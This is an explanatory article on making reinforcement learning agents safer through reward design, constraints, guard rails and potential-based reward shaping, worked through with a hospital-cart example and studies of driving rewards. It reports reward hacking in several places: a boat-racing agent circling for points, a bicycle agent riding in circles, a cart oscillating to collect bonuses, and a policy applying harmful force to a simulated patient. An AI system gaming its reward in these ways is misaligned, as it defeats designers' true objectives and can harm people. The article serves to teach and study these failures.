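# Reward design and guard rails as safety measures in deployed reinforcement learning agents

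## Agents, rewards and guard rails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is the agent, whatever it acts on is the environment, and the reward is a number that the designers compute from what happens there. The method won wide public attention when AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. Engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare, where a bad action has worse consequences than losing a game. An agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and some of those actions may do harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even after training, an agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

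Designers can make a reinforcement learning agent safer in two ways. They can change what the agent is rewarded for, so that the behaviour they want earns the most reward. They can also add limits that the agent must obey, however much reward it loses.

### The training loop

A reinforcement learning agent could control a motorised cart that carries supplies around a hospital. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which describes where the cart is and what it carries, and picks an action, such as moving one step along a corridor. The action leads to a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats until the trip ends. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule for picking an action in each state. After a batch of trips, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The cart then makes more trips under the adjusted policy,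 and the algorithm uses the data from those trips for the next adjustment.

The training algorithm searches for the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip, rather than the largest reward at each step. A cart that always takes the step with the largest immediate reward may never reach its destination.

The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities $P$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Training then amounts to one problem:

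$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return over $T$ steps, where the policy produces the actions and the environment produces the next states. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 eight steps ahead is worth about 4.3 now, whereas at $\gamma = 1$ it keeps its full value.

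Two features of the formula matter for safety. It is a sum, so a gain in one place can offset a loss in another, and an event with no term in $r$ has no direct effect on training, however bad it is. The designer also chooses the length of the sum. CHAI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a self-driving car whose objective is to minimise travel time. With this same objective, the car will behave very differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, get through a contested junction or cross a city.

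### What designers want and what the reward measures

The designers have to supply $r$, because the formula doesn't specify where it comes from. Their true objective is what they want, whether or not they can measure it. For the hospital cart, it might be that supplies arrive promptly and nobody is hurt, frightened or woken up. No sensor measures all of that, so the designers train the agent on a proxy reward, a stand-in that they build from what they can measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that proxies usually come from either a handwritten formula or a model that infers the reward from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

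A proxy reward is misspecified when the policy that earns the most of it is not the best policy for the true objective. An inaccurate proxy can therefore be harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does leaving out something that matters if the best policy stays the same.

This makes misspecification hard to spot by reading the reward function alone, because it also depends on the environment and on where the policy goes in it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* builds this into its measure of the error: it takes the gap between proxy and true reward and averages it over the states and actions that the policy visits. An overpriced action that no policy ever takes adds nothing to that average. But training moves the policy towards whatever the proxy pays for, overpriced actions included, and an error that was small at the start of training may therefore be large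 by the end. (When optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true objective, the name for it is reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, were the first to define formally.)

### Where designers can intervene

Designers must first choose which measured quantities, called reward features, enter the reward and how much weight each gets. The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for a change in another. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. It earned 1 for arriving, lost 1 for hitting an obstacle or a wall, and lost 10 for running out of time. Further terms rewarded progress towards the goal and staying in play. On the collision and time terms alone, one timeout lowers the reward as much as ten collisions, and whether that ratio is appropriate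 depends on what the obstacles are.

The deduction for hitting an obstacle is a penalty, a negative reward for an unwanted event, and enough other reward can outweigh it. A constraint instead removes the unwanted quantity from the reward and sets a separate limit on it. Training must then find the policy that earns the most reward while staying within that limit, even if exceeding it would earn more. The limit usually applies to the average over many runs, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can meet it and still fail disastrously on a single run.

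Penalties and constraints work by shaping the policy, so they offer no further protection if training has gone badly or the agent meets a situation that training never covered. A guard rail sits outside the policy and acts at run time. It checks each action that the policy proposes, lets acceptable ones through, and blocks the rest or replaces them, which is called an override. Much of the robotics literature calls a guard rail a safety filter. A shield is a guard rail that engineers compute from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. A guard rail needs its own information about what is dangerous, and errors in that information limit the protection it can give. The same article on shields gives the example of a camera system that misclassifies an object. A shield can keep the agent out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot correct the label.

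Designers add a fallback that takes control when the guard rail finds no acceptable action. The fallback can be a fixed action, such as braking or, for a drone, landing. A hospital cart might stop and call a porter. The fallback can also be a policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, the guard rail searches for an action that a learned safety estimate certifies and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, a separately trained fallback policy acts instead.

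### What changes at deployment

Once an agent leaves training and is deployed, its behavior depends a good deal on whether it keeps learning. CHAI illustrates the difference with thermostats. An ordinary thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is cold, and this rule never changes. A "smart" one may study months of past readings and adjust its rule, for instance to heat more aggressively in winter. An agent with a frozen policy resembles the ordinary thermostat. Its designers can test the policy before release and know that the same policy will be in use a year later, although its environment may have changed.

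If the agent keeps learning, the tests go out of date. The proxy reward, including any errors in it, continues to shape the policy, and the agent also learns from overrides. Failures become harder to trace because the policy, the stored data and the environment all affect one another. CHAI also describes a feedback loop that the reward function does not cover, in which a news recommender that optimises for clicks may lead editors to write different headlines. It proposes a modest remedy, a document called a Reward Report that records what the system optimises and logs every change.

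A guard rail can be present in training, in use, or in both. Adding one only at deployment is easiest because it requires no retraining. But the policy then learned in a setting where every action it chose took effect, so it may keep proposing a forbidden action that the guard rail blocks each time, an oscillation that engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) demonstrated the problem on a small Crazyflie drone. A policy trained without the guard rail followed its path poorly once the guard rail was on, while one trained with it and penalized for each correction flew more smoothly and accurately.

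The case for having the same guard rail in both places has a theorem behind it. Oh and colleagues treat the guard rail as part of the environment. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that actually goes ahead when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. The next state and the reward then both follow from $\phi(s,a)$:

$$P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)=P(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

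The result is another Markov decision process, so ordinary training methods work on it. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy for this process, run behind the same guard rail, achieves as much return as the best policy that is safe at all times. The proof assumes a perfect guard rail, one that intervenes only when an action would put the system in a state from which it could not stay safe forever. Real guard rails approximate this, and an overcautious one would reduce the return. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, the team saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a guard rail.

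Removing the guard rail after training is riskier. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to the actions after filtering, so the policy alone does not inherit it. To measure how much is lost, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot with and without a guard rail, and with and without an extra reward term that penalized unsafe proposals. They then counted how often the robot reached the goal without a collision in 1,000 random layouts.

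| Guard rail in training | Safety term in reward | Guard rail in use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 51.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 91.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 98.8% |
| Yes | No | No | 38.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.7% |

With the guard rail off, a robot that had trained behind it without a safety term did worse than one that had never had a guard rail (38.7% against 51.4%). This is probably because the guard rail had corrected every dangerous action the robot proposed, so the robot never experienced the consequences. Adding the safety term fixed most of this problem. The robot trained with both measures did hardly better with the guard rail off than the one trained with only the safety term, and the gap of 0.8 points in 1,000 layouts could easily be chance. The gap grew to about four points when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion.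 The table doesn't include a guard rail used only after training, which the drone experiment covers.

### The delivery cart

In this example, the hospital cart earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. It can take a short route of 4 steps that crosses a ward, or a long route of 8 steps that avoids it. The ward is occupied on a fifth of trips, and crossing an occupied ward causes a collision a quarter of the time, so the short route has a collision risk of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% per trip. A collision does not end the trip, and rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

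A sensor on the ward door detects whether the ward is occupied, but its signal does not reach the cart's policy. Designers often leave out information to keep the learning problem small, and CHAI warns that doing so can move the risk onto other people. For example, a self-driving car that senses only the road surface leaves it to pedestrians to keep clear. For the cart, occupancy is a matter of chance. No policy can cross when the ward is empty and go round when it is full, because the cart's observations are the same in both cases.

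| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 8 |
| Crosses the ward | Yes | No |
| Collision risk per trip | 5% | 0% |
| Return with no collision penalty | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The designers' true objective includes not running into patients, but their proxy reward has only two features, deliveries and steps. A completed trip therefore returns 6 whether or not the cart hits someone on the way.

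A policy that takes the short route through the ward with probability $p$ has an average return of $6p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 4p$ and a collision risk of $0.05p$ per trip, so both rise with $p$. Training pushes $p$ towards 1, and the cart learns to cross the ward, with a return of 6 and about 50 collisions in every 1,000 trips. If the route through the ward had been the longer one, the same reward would have taught the cart to avoid the ward, and the omission might have gone unnoticed.

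## Choosing what the reward counts and how much

The hospital cart's reward has two features, deliveries and steps, with weights of 10 and −1. Most handwritten rewards are likewise a sum of features $f_i$ with weights $w_i$, computed at every step:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,f_i(s,a)$$

Without discounting, a trip's return is the same weighted sum applied to the trip's total for each feature. Leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

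The obvious repair for the cart is to add collisions as a third feature, with a penalty of $c$ for each one. The short route then returns $6 - 0.05c$ on average, and the long route still returns 2. With a penalty of 50, the short route returns 3.5, so the cart keeps crossing the ward and hits as many people as before. With a penalty of 100, the short route returns only 1, so the cart takes the long route. The cart switches once the penalty exceeds 80, the point at which the four steps saved offset the 5% chance of a collision.

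Units matter as much as weights. Suppose each step takes five seconds, and an engineer starts logging time in seconds instead of steps but leaves the weight at −1. The detour now reduces the reward by 20 instead of 4, the penalty above which the cart takes the detour rises from 80 to 400, and a penalty of 100 no longer keeps the cart out of the ward.

Published rewards contain much larger imbalances. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list the weights that the developers of the driving simulator CARLA used in 2017. Their reward pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 if the car is entirely on the pavement, 2 if it is entirely in the other lane, and 0.00002 for collision damage, which Knox and colleagues give on a scale from 0 to 1. At that weight, a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress makes up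 for a total wreck. If the damage scale had run to 10 million, the same weight would have made a wreck cost as much as 200 metres. (A collision also ends the trip, so the car does lose the progress it could still have made.)

Choosing the features of a reward function is no easier. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the features of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety feature deducts a fixed amount for any collision, so a slow bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, or start deducting before contact, when the estimated time to a collision gets short. A progress feature that rewards distance travelled also rewards a car for driving away from its destination. Nine of the reviewed publications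 left out comfort.

The features also come in different units, and the mathematics doesn't determine how to weigh a minute's delay against a broken leg. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) postpones the choice of weights by giving each simulated car its own random set, which the policy receives as part of its input. One network thus learns a range of driving styles, but somebody still has to pick the weights for the car that goes on the road.

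### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The 19 included every such publication they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. For ten of the 19, the "focus papers", they reconstructed the full reward, mostly by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

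| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Preference order | A worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Indifference point | The agent gains by taking risks that people would refuse | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Learnable loophole | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case; a racing car that hugged the centre of the track |
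| 5. Missing feature | An outcome that matters has no term | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant features | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 focus papers |

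The first check is for bonuses that reward habits such as staying in the middle of the lane, because these bonuses can change which policy is best. One of the rewards deducts a little for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

The second check needs only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. On a 1 km route, the CARLA reward gives the crash 501 points (500 for distance and 3 for speed, less 2 for leaving the lane) and the parked car 0. Seven of the nine focus papers that allowed the comparison used rewards that scored the crash higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a metric of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a human stakeholder's.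 The metric can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

A feature can also be flawed regardless of its weight. For example, the share of the route completed gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, even though it seems like a natural measure of progress. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

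### How much risk the agent accepts

Two of the nine rewards did score the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the crash probability above which staying parked was the better choice.

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections. It pays 1 for reaching the far side and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. The three outcomes then have these returns:

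- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway takes 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying put until time runs out takes 100 steps and returns −1.

If $p$ is the probability of a successful crossing, the agent is indifferent between driving and staying put when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{9.1}{10.9}\approx 0.835$$

Driving therefore earns more than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its trips, or about one in six. At that rate it completes about five crossings for each crash. Counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, it drives 0.11 km per collision.

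The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty of at least 500 that rises with speed. Its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for it, but their own formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

The human benchmark is the crash rate for US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37, an estimate of the effect of drink-driving. This implies that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would earn as much as a parked one. To hold the intersection car to the teenager's crash rate, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000, because 2,000 km is 100,000 crossings and each successful crossing returns 1.8 more than waiting.

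Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and with a huge penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

The comparison with people is rough because the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, the path lengths and speeds are partly guesses, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. These problems are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000. But an indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. A collision still takes 10 off the intersection car's reward, so training favours avoiding one whenever doing so loses no reward. The low penalty matters when the safer choice takes longer, as the cart's long route does.

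### Tuning by trial and error

The eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had all followed roughly the same process: they trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and trained it again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. They then studied the effects of designing rewards this way.

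The test task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to be free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The rankings had little in common, which suggests that how well a reward works depends on these settings. The correlations ran from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, the highest correlation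 between any two was 0.25. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since each ranking used ten training runs per reward, but the largest gaps held up in 1,000 further runs. One reward that worked well at a discount factor of 0.8 scored less than a quarter as much at 0.99.

They then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a cash bonus for the ten best agents. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates with experience of reinforcement learning. The best policy under the chosen reward was the right one for 25 of the 30 people when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written a reward for the wrong task.

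Overfitting, where a reward suits one learning set-up but loses its advantage in another, was also common. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues ran this test with their own settings, so a discarded reward may well have done worse in the participant's own set-up.

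Most of the wrong tasks arose because participants rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both, which looks sensible as a rating of states. Under this reward, however, an agent that stands at the water collects 0.3 at every step, and the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. About 83% of participants rated states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. The study covers a single toy task, but a real driving reward has more numbers that a designer could get wrong.

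### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already proposed that an agent allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence about the true objective and interpreting it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so she doesn't think about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have led to the same driving on the training map, so her reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

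To make this precise, let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde F$ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde F\right)$$

Under this model, designers tend to write weights that produce truly good behaviour in the training environment, and $\beta$ expresses how good they are at it. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over the true weights $w^*$ from the designer's weights $\tilde w$. With no lava in training, the lava total in $\tilde F$ is zero, so the robot stays as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start. It then plans cautiously by sampling several possible sets of true weights and scoring each step with the set that gives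 it the lowest reward.

The same reasoning would help the cart. Suppose its designers tested it in an empty building, where it could not hit anyone, and gave collisions a weight of zero. From the cart's information, the true penalty might be 0, 50 or 200. The short route would then be worth 6, 3.5 or −4 respectively, and the long route would be worth 2 in every case. A cart that chose the route with the better worst case would take the long route.

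In simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each patch of ground. The advantage shrank when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted all ground into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about it.

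Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot using this method will avoid anything its designer never considered, even something valuable like a pot of gold. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum, and their algorithm has to solve a planning problem as part of each inference, which is slow in complex environments.

Researchers had expected the next step to be asking the designer for input. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) moves in that direction by choosing test environments for the designer to look at. In trials with a simulated designer, this method recovered better driving rewards than showing random or difficult-looking environments. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

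### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have since used language models to automate much of this trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy scores best. The language model then receives a record of how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch. In one run on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, policies trained on eight candidate rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

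That run comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of six such methods on the same tests by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh. Rewards written this way typically score far better than handwritten ones. But they are still mostly weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, which probably explains why extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. Of the 30 design choices tested, only four clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Booth and colleagues had found that a reward tuned in one set-up often fails in another, and the techniques for automating the tuning also seem to transfer poorly between set-ups.

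A high score did not guarantee good behaviour. One policy learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's own reward was at fault, since scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the study, but the force measurement and the scripted robots' scores don't depend on their opinion.

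Some newer systems try to give the language model better feedback. *RDA* (2026) criticizes Eureka's feedback as purely numerical, and adds a model that examines images of the robot and reports which part of the task went wrong. This helps only with visible faults. The two raters' judgements of whether a task had succeeded correlated strongly with the benchmark for the robot arm (0.78) but weakly for patient care (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. A model that judges from images will probably have the same difficulty. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the complexity of the generated rewards to treating a long task as a whole, and splits the task into short subtasks.

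Rewards written by language models have done worse in medicine. *medR* (2026) had several language models write reward code for treatment decisions and found the results consistently worse than its own method, which gives the reward a fixed mathematical structure. GPT-5's reward for treating sepsis scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

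### When a simple reward is enough

Some researchers think most of this tuning is unnecessary. Every algorithm available to Booth's participants could learn Hungry Thirsty from the plain reward, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise. For two of the algorithms, no other reward in the comparison did better than the plain one, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

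Simple rewards for driving had once worked only on roads without other traffic, so designers added terms for speed, position and comfort to give the agent more feedback. *CaRL* (2025) re-examined simple rewards using larger mini-batches, the sets of samples from which the algorithm computes each update of the network. Raising the size from 256 to 1,024 drastically improved performance with a simple reward, which overtook that of an established complex one. With a complex reward, a fourfold increase made performance much worse because the policy got stuck in a local optimum, a way of driving that no small change would improve.

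*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, warns that oversimplified rewards can also trap agents in local optima. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds extra reward terms useful in practice, although a bonus for keeping to the lane centre, combined with safety terms, may teach a car to crawl behind slower traffic.

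The findings are consistent with each other if a simple reward works only with enough data. The agent has to succeed by chance often enough to learn what success is, and each update has to use enough experience for the signal from those successes to be detectable. Hungry Thirsty meets both requirements easily, while driving in traffic seems to meet them only with large batches.

A simple reward must also cover every outcome that matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one driving network on a reward with terms for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and an identical network on a reward that added terms for comfort, speed and lane position. The first reward has no term for harsh braking, so more data would not teach the car to brake gently for its passengers' comfort. Similarly, more trips would not teach the cart to avoid collisions while its reward leaves them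 out.

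## When bonus rewards for progress change the behaviour

An agent that earns a reward only at its goal learns nothing about the goal until it gets there by accident. An untrained hospital cart picks its steps more or less at random. If it can move in four directions, it has a 1 in 256 chance of taking the four right steps of the short route in a row, so a few thousand practice trips will include some direct deliveries. On a route of 20 steps, the chance is about 1 in a trillion. The cart might still reach its destination by a roundabout route, but until it does, every step brings the same penalty of 1, so the rewards give the training algorithm no basis for favouring one step over another.

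Designers often add a shaping reward, a bonus for progress towards the goal. This is tempting in driving because, as Knox and colleagues note, much of the value of a drive comes at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that led to it.

### A bonus the cart can collect forever

Suppose the designers give the cart 3 for each step that brings it nearer to its destination and nothing for a step away. Every step still carries a penalty of 1, so a step nearer earns 2 and a step away loses 1. Delivering by the short route now earns 10 − 4 + 12 = 18. A cart that takes one step forward and one step back gains 1 and ends up where it started, so it can repeat the trip. After 40 steps it has earned 20, more than from a direct delivery, and it can still deliver later. Another round trip always adds 1, so without a time limit the cart can always earn more by delaying delivery. A larger reward for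 delivery only changes how long the cart must go back and forth to earn more than it would by delivering directly.

Discounting can hide the fault. From one step short of the destination, delivering earns 12. Stepping back and forth forever from the same spot earns

$$-1+2\gamma-\gamma^2+2\gamma^3-\dots=\frac{2\gamma-1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which exceeds 12 once $\gamma$ is above about 0.96. An engineer who tested this reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ would see a cart that delivers. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy never delivers.

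### A bicycle and a boat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in a simulated bicycle. The agent had to keep the bicycle upright and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away, using a separate neural network for each task. In the first experiments, it received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the roughly half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost no reward on the rest.

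In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a row of states with the same bonus and step penalty as the cart example. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but circling is still the better choice.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect this aim, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

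The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That term fits the points' purpose, but in OpenAI's account the score was the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing.

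### Bonuses that cancel out

The cart, the bicycle and the boat all collected a bonus for an advance that they then undid, or that the game undid for them, at no charge. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must take to rule this out. The designer first assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which works like the height of a point on a hill. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

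$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains a bonus when it climbs and loses the same amount when it comes back down. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a trip of $N$ steps through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, with reward $r_t$ at step $t$:

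$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t\;+\;\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state between the first and last contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. The terms would not cancel if the designer used a different $\gamma$ in the bonus than in training.

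The agent cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the trip starts in $s_0$ before the agent acts. The other term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, vanishes if the last state has zero potential. It also vanishes if the trip never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this also preserves near-optimal policies, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

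For the cart, let $\Phi$ be −3 times the number of steps remaining on the shortest path to the destination, so the potential is −12 at the start and 0 at the destination. With no discounting, a step nearer earns a bonus of 3, as before, but a step away now loses 3. The bonuses from going back and forth cancel, and the cart still receives the penalty for two steps.

| Behaviour | No bonus | 3 for each step nearer | Potential-based bonus |
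|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Long route | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| One step forward, one step back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The plain bonus distorts the choice of route even for a cart that never turns back. The first two steps of the long route take the cart further from its destination and the other six bring it nearer, so it collects 18 in bonuses, against 12 on the short route. The extra 6 outweighs the four steps that the short route saves. This sends the cart round the ward, but only because the ward happens to lie on the short route. The potential-based bonus adds 12 to both routes, so the gap between them stays at 4.

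### Why other bonuses carry a risk

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus that is not a difference in potential may make a worse policy optimal. The cart's two routes suggest why. Without discounting, such a bonus must add up to different totals along some pair of paths between the same two states. If the original rewards for those paths differ by less than the bonus totals do, the bonus can reverse the paths' order.

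Some other bonuses are harmless in some environments. In a one-way corridor with a single route, a bonus of 3 for each step nearer would do no damage, because every cart would collect the same total. A small enough bonus would also be harmless on the cart's map. With a bonus of $b$ for each step nearer, going back and forth earns $b - 2$ every two steps, and the long route returns $2 + 6b$ against $6 + 4b$ for the short one, so both problems appear only when $b$ exceeds 2. But the designers need to know the map and the step cost to calculate this limit, whereas the potential-based form is safe without either.

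*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) connects the theorem to physics, where the work done against gravity also depends only on where a path starts and ends. It treats the bonus as the gradient of the potential and uses this to strengthen the 1999 results on when potential-based shaping is the only reward addition that is always safe.

### How trips end

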